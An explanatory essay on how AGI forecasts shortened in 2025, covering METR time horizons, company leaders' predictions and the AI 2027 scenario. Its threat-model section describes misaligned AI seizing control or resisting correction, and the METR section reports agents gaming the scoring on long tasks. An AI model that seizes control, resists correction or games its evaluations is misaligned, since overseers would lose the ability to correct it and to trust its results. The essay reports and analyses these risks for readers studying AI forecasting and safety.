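# Shortened AGI timelines and the turn to planning for society after AGI in 2025

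## AGI forecasts, society after AGI and two kinds of threat model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and forecasters define it differently. In early 2025 many forecasters, and the heads of several AI companies, said it might be only a few years away. That year researchers, charities and companies began to plan for life after AGI. They asked how people would get an income, why governments would still need their citizens, and whether humans would keep much influence.

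Forecasts of near AGI may have caused the planning for society after AGI. People who make this claim often add that the prospect of near AGI shifted concern from AI systems seizing power to humans losing influence through economic and political change. Both claims depend on a few terms that people in the field use loosely, starting with "timeline".

### What a timeline is a timeline of

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. People usually give it as a single number ("I have a two-year timeline"), but that number summarizes, or should summarize, a probability distribution, with some chance of reaching the milestone in 2027, some in 2028, some in the 2040s and some chance of never reaching it.

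An AGI forecast can depend more on the choice of milestone than on anything the forecaster believes about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They also estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For that question, they were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, and the 50% date was 2116. It's hard to see how machines could outperform humans at every task and still be unable to do some occupation, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

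Tighter definitions help, but they don't make the dates agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert forecast this for 2050. The median expert also gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, so a headline about the same survey could use either date.

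Even the 2050 figure is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so a median date of 2050, taken at face value, implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then. The experts also gave a conditional 75% chance by 2065, which works out at about 60%. The year with an even chance of AGI therefore falls between 2050 and 2065.

### The most likely year and the median year

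Suppose a forecaster holds the following (invented) beliefs about AGI, and gives no single year after 2029 more than 10%.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| Later, or never | 49% | |

The mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, is 2027. The median, the date by which AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, is in 2029. This forecaster can name 2027 as the most likely year and still think there is a 74% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

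The median and the mode can also move separately. If the forecaster moves five percentage points from 2028 to the late 2030s, the running total at the end of 2029 drops to 46%, so the median moves to 2030 or later while the mode stays the same.

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group complained that The Guardian, The Independent and others had compared its old most likely year with a newer result from median settings of its model. When the most likely year falls before the median, as it does in the table, such a comparison makes any delay look longer than it was.

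*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* explains that anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving has no finite average arrival date, so they can't state their timeline as an average. Its author guesses that most people mean the median when they quote a timeline. That seems right for published forecasts, but in conversation it's often unclear what people mean.

### What the date leaves open

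Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and a forecast of AGI in 2028 is compatible with almost any takeoff speed. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff as the time from AGI to superintelligence. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured it as the time from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (by their economic value in 2020) to AI that can automate all of them, so his takeoff ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins.

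Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, considers a scenario on the blog Planned Obsolescence in which AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics by 2028. On the fast view, an intelligence explosion follows. AI does the research that improves AI, becomes vastly superhuman within months, and soon afterwards produces technology that humans would have needed centuries to invent. On the slow view, that feedback loop starts only once machines also do the physical work behind AI, so the world becomes unrecognisable over years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, with research speeding up somewhat or continuing at its old pace. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't much concerned about AI expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform anything.

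Forecasters can adjust their dates for different AI milestones in opposite directions. In January 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the full automation of coding about a year and a half later than the group's model did. But Lifland expected AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier than the model's date, because Lifland thought the model's takeoff was too slow.

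### Society after AGI, before 2025

Post-AGI society is the economy, politics and culture that would exist once AI can do nearly all the work humans do. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (2025) announced a December 2025 meeting to make sense of how that world might look "and what we should do about it now". The focus on what to do now was new. People had long imagined such societies, but mostly as distant or as a puzzle for philosophers.

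*The Age of Em*, by the economist Hanson (2016), is probably the most detailed attempt to forecast society after AGI. An "em" is a brain emulation, made by scanning a human brain and running a model with the same connections on a fast computer. It can be copied as often as there are jobs to fill. Hanson assumed that ems are cheap and used standard results from economics, physics and the social sciences to work out the consequences. In his scenario, wages fall to about the cost of running an em, the economy doubles every few weeks, and all humans have to retire, though collectively they are rich. Hanson expected cheap ems "within perhaps a century".

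Hanson did give practical advice in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for a research group on the digital economy. He said that the em revolution wouldn't happen soon but might take only five years once it began, so people should prepare in advance by holding assets or insurance, getting ready to loosen regulation quickly, and considering teaching their children to be willing to emigrate to the new civilisation. He added that his book was too new for world leaders to have heard of it. This was a kind of planning, but the event had no date and there was no institution to carry out the plan.

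The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that humanity has built superintelligence safely and used it well, and asks what would give life meaning once human effort served no practical purpose. Bostrom described the challenge as "not technological but philosophical and spiritual". The abstract of a *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) states the book's premise as humans having already come through the technological, moral and political challenges. Researchers in 2025 wanted to work on those political challenges. The book's premise also does not depend on a date, and a writer for The Independent described its deep future as possibly years or possibly millennia away.

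Specialists shared the impression that society after AGI was a neglected subject, though two books are too few to establish this, and economists had been studying machines that replace workers outright since well before 2025. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who helped to organise a workshop on the subject in July 2025, said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that he hoped it would make people realise that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there".

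### Takeover and structural threat models

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how harm from AI would come about. In a takeover threat model, misaligned AI systems (those whose goals differ from what people wanted) deliberately seize control from humans.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) describes the conventional picture of AI risk as a sudden, decisive catastrophe and traces the reasoning behind it to two ideas. One is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have practically any goal. The other is that most goals share useful sub-goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's well-known illustration, a superintelligence whose only aim is to make paperclips might eliminate humans, without malice, because they could turn it off or because their bodies contain usable material.

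In a structural threat model, harm comes from competition, incentives and institutions, and no AI has to plot against anyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed this perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because analysts had been sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, and some dangers fitted neither. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped bring on the war, even though the trains ran as intended.

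Their modern example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. A more careful engineer might have helped, but the pressure to impress would have remained.

| | Takeover | Structural |
|---|---|---|
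| What the AI systems do | Pursue goals of their own and seize control | May do just what their owners and users ask |
| Source of the harm | Misaligned goals in very capable systems | Competition, incentives and institutions |
| Usual pace | Abrupt | Gradual |
| Usual remedy | Make AI systems safe, and contain them | Change incentives, laws and institutions |

Real accounts don't divide as neatly as the table does. In Kasirzadeh's alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller AI harms wear down institutions until a shock causes a collapse, and some of those harms are malicious, such as cyberattacks and propaganda. Competition can also make a takeover more likely if companies in a race cut corners on safety. In power concentration scenarios, a small group of humans, rather than an AI, plots to gain lasting control by using AI.

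At the start of 2025, most of the field's attention was on the takeover model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, distinguished "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people hand decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. It noted that unintended active loss of control had received the most attention from researchers. The takeover model has remained prominent since. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the same division and covers only power-seeking AI, because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

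### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Much of their influence is unintended, because companies need workers, workers spend their wages on things they want, and a government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to look after them. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human workers and close human oversight lose to firms that don't. Wages shrink, and so does consumers' influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because companies that have grown rich on AI can spend money shaping policy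 and public opinion. Eventually, humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. This could happen without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or coordinated grab for power, even if each AI system followed its designers' intentions.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the milder one, humans stay wealthy through shares or a basic income, and growth figures would look very strong, but the economy gradually shifts toward purposes other than their own. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

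The obvious objection is that if AI-run companies still have human shareholders, and the AI systems do what the shareholders want, then some humans keep the money and the influence. That would concentrate power, which is bad for nearly everyone, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI labour will probably be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for humans to oversee. That's plausible, but it's an assertion about systems nobody has built, and much of their argument depends on it.

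### What would count as evidence

If the gradual disempowerment argument works at all, it works whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2070. Any link between short timelines and interest in this kind of threat therefore has to be shown with evidence about what people did and why. Whether short timelines *ought* to favour one threat model over the other is a separate dispute. The evidence also has to rule out the possibility that visible improvements in AI changed both the forecasts and the planning at the same time.

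The most direct evidence for the causal claim is the reasons people gave. If funders, founders and researchers wrote that they were acting because AGI might be near, that supports the claim but doesn't prove it, since stressing urgency can also help attract donations.

Some of the relevant work came before the forecasts of early 2025 and so can't be a result of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 and Kasirzadeh in January 2024, while *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025, too early for the rest of that year's forecasts to have prompted it. Short timelines weren't new in 2025 either. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had held a median AGI forecast of 2027 since December 2022, and in February 2025 he moved it later, to 2028. If forecasts did prompt the planning, it may have been because more people, and more prominent ones, were making them.

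Forecasts lengthened in late 2025 and shortened again in 2026, which provides about the best test available of whether timelines drove the planning. If they did, planning should have slowed and then picked up again, after some lag. But the test is weak, because the medians of the AI Futures Project's two main forecasters moved by only about two to four years, and an organisation with staff and a grant doesn't close because AGI now looks more likely in 2030 than in 2028. Continued planning would therefore be only mild evidence against the causal claim, while a sharp decline after such a small change would be strong evidence for it.

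## Late 2024 to March 2025: forecasts of AGI move closer

For years, companies had made each generation of language models clearly better by training it with more text and more computing power. By late 2024, according to reports relayed by Windows Central, the gains were shrinking because there wasn't enough good new text. At about the same time OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, unveiled its first "reasoning models", o1 and o3. These improved in a different way, and many people concluded that AGI was close.

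In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) attributes much of the change in mood to these two models. He got very excited about them himself, so he is a good witness, though he was looking back a year later.

### How reasoning models worked

OpenAI trained the models by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, on problems whose answers are easy to check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model attempts a hard problem many times, and most attempts fail. When one reaches the right answer, the training process adjusts the model to make similar reasoning more likely. An attempt may run to hundreds of pages, but the model learns only whether the final answer was right, not which steps led to it. The method therefore takes a lot of computation for the amount the model learns, but it doesn't run out of text,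 because the model produces its own.

The models also ran differently. Earlier ones had mostly begun answering straight away, whereas a reasoning model works through the problem at length first. Letting it think for longer tends to improve the answer. At first it was hard for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from longer thinking. For a forecaster this matters a great deal, because a company pays for training once but pays for thinking time on every question. (The answer, when analysts worked it out, was one of the reasons forecasts lengthened again later in 2025.)

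AGI would have to do much more than mathematics and programming. A computer can test a program in seconds, but there is no quick test of whether someone has organised a good conference. If the training only helped where answers can be checked, it would produce a model that was excellent at mathematics and programming but couldn't do most jobs.

When companies fine-tuned earlier models to follow instructions, the helpful behaviour spread to almost everything users asked for. People hoped reasoning would spread in the same way, from proofs and programs to booking flights and running projects. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin he had seen this as one plausible route to very fast progress. The precedent was probably weaker than it looked, because following instructions may mostly have drawn on abilities the models already had, and there was less reason to think they already knew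 how to run a project.

Skill at coding was especially important, even if it did not carry over to other tasks, because AI companies build AI by writing code. A model that was good at little else might still speed up work on its successors.

### What the company leaders said

In early January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". According to Time, OpenAI has traditionally defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Altman's post, as quoted in the Inquirer's *Sam Altman reaffirms OpenAI's work towards superintelligence* (2025), also described a move into the "next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning". This suggests that his confidence came from these reasoning models.

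Altman told Bloomberg in an interview that AGI would "probably get developed" during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, though his much-quoted sentence gave no date. He also called AGI "a very sloppy term". A month earlier he had guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", with a long stretch between AGI and superintelligence, which implies a fairly slow takeoff.

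Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, another leading AI company, dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and it can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and he summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a far higher standard than matching capable humans. Amodei thought powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but might take much longer, and he spent most of the essay on the good it could do once it arrived.

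By January 2025 Amodei was less guarded. At the World Economic Forum in Davos he told CNBC that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" would emerge in the "next two or three years" (Browne, 2025, *AI that can match humans at any task...*), which means 2027 or early 2028. A year later he wrote in a new essay that powerful AI might be as little as one to two years away (Fortune, 2026). That points to the same dates, although the milestone in the two statements isn't quite the same.

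Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was the most cautious of the three. In a 23 January interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he said AGI was "probably three to five years away". He meant a system with all human cognitive capabilities, and he thought current models still lacked several, including long-term memory, planning at several levels, and the ability to come up with important new ideas. His test was whether an AI could have invented the game of Go, or arrived at relativity from what Einstein knew.

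At a briefing in London on 17 March, Hassabis gave a longer range of "the next five to 10 years", according to *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years...* (Burleigh, 2025). Taken literally, his forecast had moved from 2028–2030 to 2030–2035 in less than two months. He may not have changed his mind, since he said only that many of the missing capabilities would "start coming to the fore" in that period. Still, the March statement is an odd example of a rush towards shorter forecasts.

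On 6 March, Anthropic (2025) included a forecast in its recommendations to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was drawing up an AI action plan. It wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". When it announced the submission on its website, the company stated the forecast more strongly: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had said only that powerful AI could come that early.

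Elsewhere the submission was less cautious, stating without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", that is, by January 2029. Its list of the properties of powerful AI omitted the millions of copies and the superhuman speed described in Amodei's essay, so its definition was a little less demanding, at least as written.

### Whether the leaders were selling something

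Company leaders gain from predicting that AGI is near, which is an obvious reason to distrust their forecasts. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year. According to Time, it had projected that annual losses could reach $14 billion by 2026, and it didn't expect a profit until 2029. It had to convince investors that something enormously valuable was on the way. In its submission, Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, tighter limits on chip exports to China, and AI added to every federal job that involves processing text, images, audio or video. These measures would help Anthropic, and they all sound more reasonable if powerful AI is two years away.

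OpenAI also had a contractual interest in AGI. Under its agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI. But the agreement reportedly defined AGI as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, so a confident public statement about AGI wouldn't have ended Microsoft's access.

The leaders' behaviour fits this charge only in part. Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that on 20 January, two weeks after his blog post, Altman was trying to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Hassabis criticised people who hyped AI for business reasons. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, a Chinese technology company that also sells AI, had said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. Company heads with similar incentives gave dates ranging from 2026 to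 after 2034, so incentives can't fully explain their forecasts.

The need for investors also explains why AI companies predicted AGI so soon better than it explains why their predictions moved closer, since they needed investors in 2023 as well. That need did grow as models became more expensive, but something else probably moved the dates. One way to check is to look at forecasters who had no company to promote.

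### Forecasters outside the companies

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of forecasters. Each group gave a 25% chance of AGI by the date shown below, so these dates are considerably earlier than medians.

| Group, and year of forecast | 25% chance by | Milestone | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, 2025 | 2026 | Unclear | Incentive to hype; too optimistic in the past |
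| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | AI does every task better than humans | Not trained forecasters; inconsistent answers |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, 2025 | 2027 | Four-part test that includes robotics | Participants seem unusually keen on AI |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Same as Metaculus | Little knowledge of AI; forecast made before ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters, 2023 | About 2029 | Same as Metaculus | Members selected for interest in AI |

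(Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events over the next few years. Nobody knows how well that skill carries over to a question like AGI.)

The figure for company leaders is the least reliable in the table, because the leaders hadn't given probabilities and, of the statements above, only Amodei's October essay and Anthropic's submission mention 2026. 80,000 Hours still thought the leaders' views deserved some weight, because they can see the next generation of models before anyone else and had been among the most accurate about recent progress. It guessed that they would be too optimistic, but maybe only by a few years.

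Three of the five rows were already old forecasts by March 2025. There were only 33 superforecasters in the 2022 group, and they had already been wrong about how quickly companies would scale up the computing power used for training. The 2023 researchers came from the same large survey whose "every task" and "every occupation" dates were 69 years apart. Researchers had also underestimated AI's near-term progress. In 2022, those surveyed thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027. A year later they said 2025, though AI could arguably do it already.

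The Metaculus forecast was current and gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2031, whereas in 2020 the median had been about 50 years away. But passing its test isn't quite the same as reaching AGI. The test is too hard because it requires an AI to be good at robotics, which lags behind, and too easy because an AI could pass without being able to carry out long projects or have an original scientific idea.

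80,000 Hours concluded that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, though many experts disagreed. The evidence supports this modest claim. 80,000 Hours also wrote that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. That is less certain, because it had only one forecast from the 2022 superforecasters.

Much of the shortening came before o1. The researchers' date for AI that outperforms humans at every task moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Samotsvety's forecast also moved much closer between those years. ChatGPT and the models behind it probably caused these changes. Reasoning models arrived when many people already expected AGI within a decade or two, and just when the older method seemed to be faltering.

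The people who spent the most time on the question didn't all move their forecasts in the same direction, either. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by his colleague Eli Lifland and the researcher Nikola Jurkovic. They estimated when AI would master the existing tests of research engineering, then added time for everything the tests leave out. Kokotajlo suspected that the slowdown in ordinary training had also made him more receptive to the argument.

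The same line of work had moved Lifland in the opposite direction. According to the AI Futures Project, his median went from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 that December, because an early version of the group's model gave shorter timelines than he expected and AI had scored better on research-engineering tasks than he would have guessed. By April 2025 it was 2031, and the gap between the two forecasters had narrowed from five years in December to three.

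### METR's time horizons

In the second half of March 2025, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a paper that measured AI by the length of the tasks it could complete. This gave the debate a long-running trend in units that anyone could understand, which it had lacked. The paper came too late to have caused the leaders' forecasts in January or Anthropic's submission, but it soon became standard evidence for and against them.

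For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, nearly all related to software. The shortest took a person about a second. One three-second task was to identify which of four files was a shell script, and a nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One of the longer tasks, at eight hours, was to make a program for testing financial trades run about 30 times faster.

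To measure task length, METR timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the average (geometric mean) time of the successful attempts, though the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

AI agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

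chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals 50% at zero. Fitting the curve gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the agent's time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the agent has a 50% chance of success. A horizon of one hour means the agent succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human an hour. It doesn't mean the agent can work by itself for an hour, and agents are usually much faster than people at the tasks they complete.

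The last step was to plot the horizons against the models' release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had one of just under an hour. On a logarithmic scale the points lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the original doubling time as 212 days. A later version of the study, which added o3, put it at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

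Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes a little over seven doublings. At seven months each, that is four years and four months, which gives a date of mid-2029. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031. Even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, the month-long horizon would arrive only about two years later.

But a month-long horizon on METR's tasks wouldn't be AGI, partly because it's measured at a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs. The horizon at 80% is four to six times shorter, so an agent with a one-hour horizon can manage tasks of perhaps 12 minutes at that rate. If the same curve held at the extremes, the agent's 99% horizon would be about 17 seconds. METR doesn't have enough data to measure reliability that high, so the last figure is only illustrative.

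The tasks are also tidier than real work, since they are self-contained and a computer can score them. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, although they were improving at a similar rate on those. The human times come from people who were new to the task. On some issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. Nearly all the tasks involve software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs.

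The measured trend has since sped up. In January METR (2026) released new estimates based on 228 tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old tasks. For those released since 2024 it was 89 days, though that figure rests on few models. As of October 2026 the post-2023 figure was about 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At 131 days per doubling, the calculation above gives a month-long horizon in late 2027 rather than mid-2029.

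Some of this speed-up came from changing the tasks. With the new set, METR's estimates for old models went down and those for recent models went up, which makes the trend line steeper. Measurements on the longest tasks are also less reliable, since only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have lengths based on human attempts. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate because the agent had gamed the scoring. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so it can no longer use its tasks to distinguish between the strongest models.

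Doublings of the time horizon may also not represent equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, so roughly three of the four doublings between it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within this easier range.

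In March 2025 that would have been a good reason to expect a slowdown, but none came. By November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of more than five hours, about two and a half doublings in nine months, all on the harder part of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself.

### Anthropic's date against the trend

People often cited METR's trend in support of short timelines, but Ryan Greenblatt used it to argue that Anthropic's timeline was too short. In late 2025, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, he tried to restate the company's forecast so that it could be proved wrong. Some of Anthropic's wording suggested a probability above 50% and some only a substantial chance, so he assumed about 50%. He took powerful AI to mean systems that could do virtually all the work of AI research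 and development, and most remote white-collar work. If AI obviously couldn't do any of this by the start of July 2027, the forecast would have failed.

Greenblatt's own estimate was about 6%, though he thought AI at least this capable was more likely than not within ten years. His main objection was that Anthropic's date required progress much faster than the trend. METR's trend line implied a time horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026, or about 3 hours at 80% reliability. He thought AI would have to fully automate research engineering by about December 2026 for powerful AI to arrive by March 2027.

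He also expected the last stage of automating engineering to be slow. METR compares AI with good engineers, but full automation means beating the best engineers at the hardest tasks, inside a company's own messy code. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as productive, AI progress might become only about 70% faster, because research depends on much more than engineering. There might be a further gap, possibly of one to four years, between automating engineering and powerful AI.

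Amodei also made a prediction in 2025 that could be checked early, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this hadn't happened on time, although he thought the share of code was a poor measure. Anthropic's employees said its models sped them up by 20 to 40%, even though AI was probably already writing most of the code they kept.

Greenblatt had some sympathy for the counterargument that a trend based on years of models that couldn't do software engineering on their own might not predict the next year well, especially once companies set out to train for long tasks. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do this work, and now it was fairly good at it. This made him less certain, but he still thought powerful AI by early 2027 would be unlikely even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026.

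He was too cautious in the part of his argument that relied on METR's trend. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Metavert describes leading models as probably having time horizons of 16 hours or more, or 3 to 4 hours at 80% reliability. AI had reached the level he extrapolated for December by about the middle of the year. This does less to weaken his argument about the gap between long software tasks and powerful AI. He had also written in advance that he would raise his 6% estimate to about 15% if, by June 2026, AI was making engineers at AI companies about three times as productive and usually completing tasks of several weeks.

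## April 2025: the AI 2027 scenario and the society it describes

On 3 April 2025, about two weeks after METR published its time horizons, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing what the world might be like in the years around AGI. The story starts in mid-2025, follows AI through 2027 as it overtakes humans at everything, and continues into the 2030s. It has two endings. In the "race" ending, AI systems kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, humans keep control of AI, but only a committee of 10 to 20 people holds that control.

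In the foreword to the PDF edition, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that society is "nowhere near prepared" if superintelligence is close, and that very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through its development. They began by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and offered the scenario as an answer to what that might look like. By their own account, then, short forecasts led them to describe society after AGI. But Kokotajlo hardly needed company leaders to persuade him, since he had published a similar scenario in August 2021 and his own forecast was already about as short as theirs. The leaders' forecasts probably did more to make other people willing to read such a scenario.

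### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project. His 2021 scenario predicted, more than a year before ChatGPT, that models would reason in written steps, that companies would spend $100 million on a training run, and that governments would restrict chip exports. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen works on the goals of AI agents, and Romeo Dean works on chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their text for AI 2027, and they say that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours".

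The AI 2027 team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then what they thought would happen next, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped it and started again, once according to the website and "many" times according to the PDF. They weren't aiming for a particular ending. The first one they finished, the race ending, followed what seemed most plausible to them at each step. They later added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

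More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts on AI or AI policy. The authors also ran tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the arrival of AGI. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The exercise begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that can replace its programmers and China has stolen a copy. Most runs end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have escalated to a world war. The scenario drew on about 25 of these exercises, and the group has since run more than 30.

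The authors started the exercises in April 2027 because it was the last point in their story that felt close to a robust prediction. The exercises therefore informed the part of the scenario about governments and power, where there are no trend lines to extend. They are good for finding moves that a lone writer would miss, but they are weak evidence of how likely those moves are, since a dozen people in an afternoon game may not behave much like a cabinet.

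### Two ways to date a superhuman coder

The story depends on the month when AI becomes able to do all the programming at a leading AI company. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that can do any coding task involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition doesn't include choosing which experiments to run.

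Their first method extends METR's trend. It starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes, and estimates when AI will reach the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median for that horizon was six weeks of work, while Lifland's was 10 years. Lifland thought METR's tidy tasks were so much easier than real work that an AI would have to be extremely good at them before it could replace an engineer. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

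They put the current doubling time at 4.5 months, between METR's seven-month average since 2019 and its faster recent trend. Then they had to decide whether it would stay there. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% longer. (Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.) If doublings shrink by 10%, the time needed for n of them is

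4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

With 2,000 hours to a working year, the forecasters' middle values work out like this:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon needed | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Doublings from 15 minutes | About 16 | About 10 |
| Months needed at a steady 4.5 months each | 73 (to spring 2031) | 45 (to late 2028) |
| Months needed if each doubling takes 10% less time | 37 (to spring 2028) | 29 (to summer 2027) |

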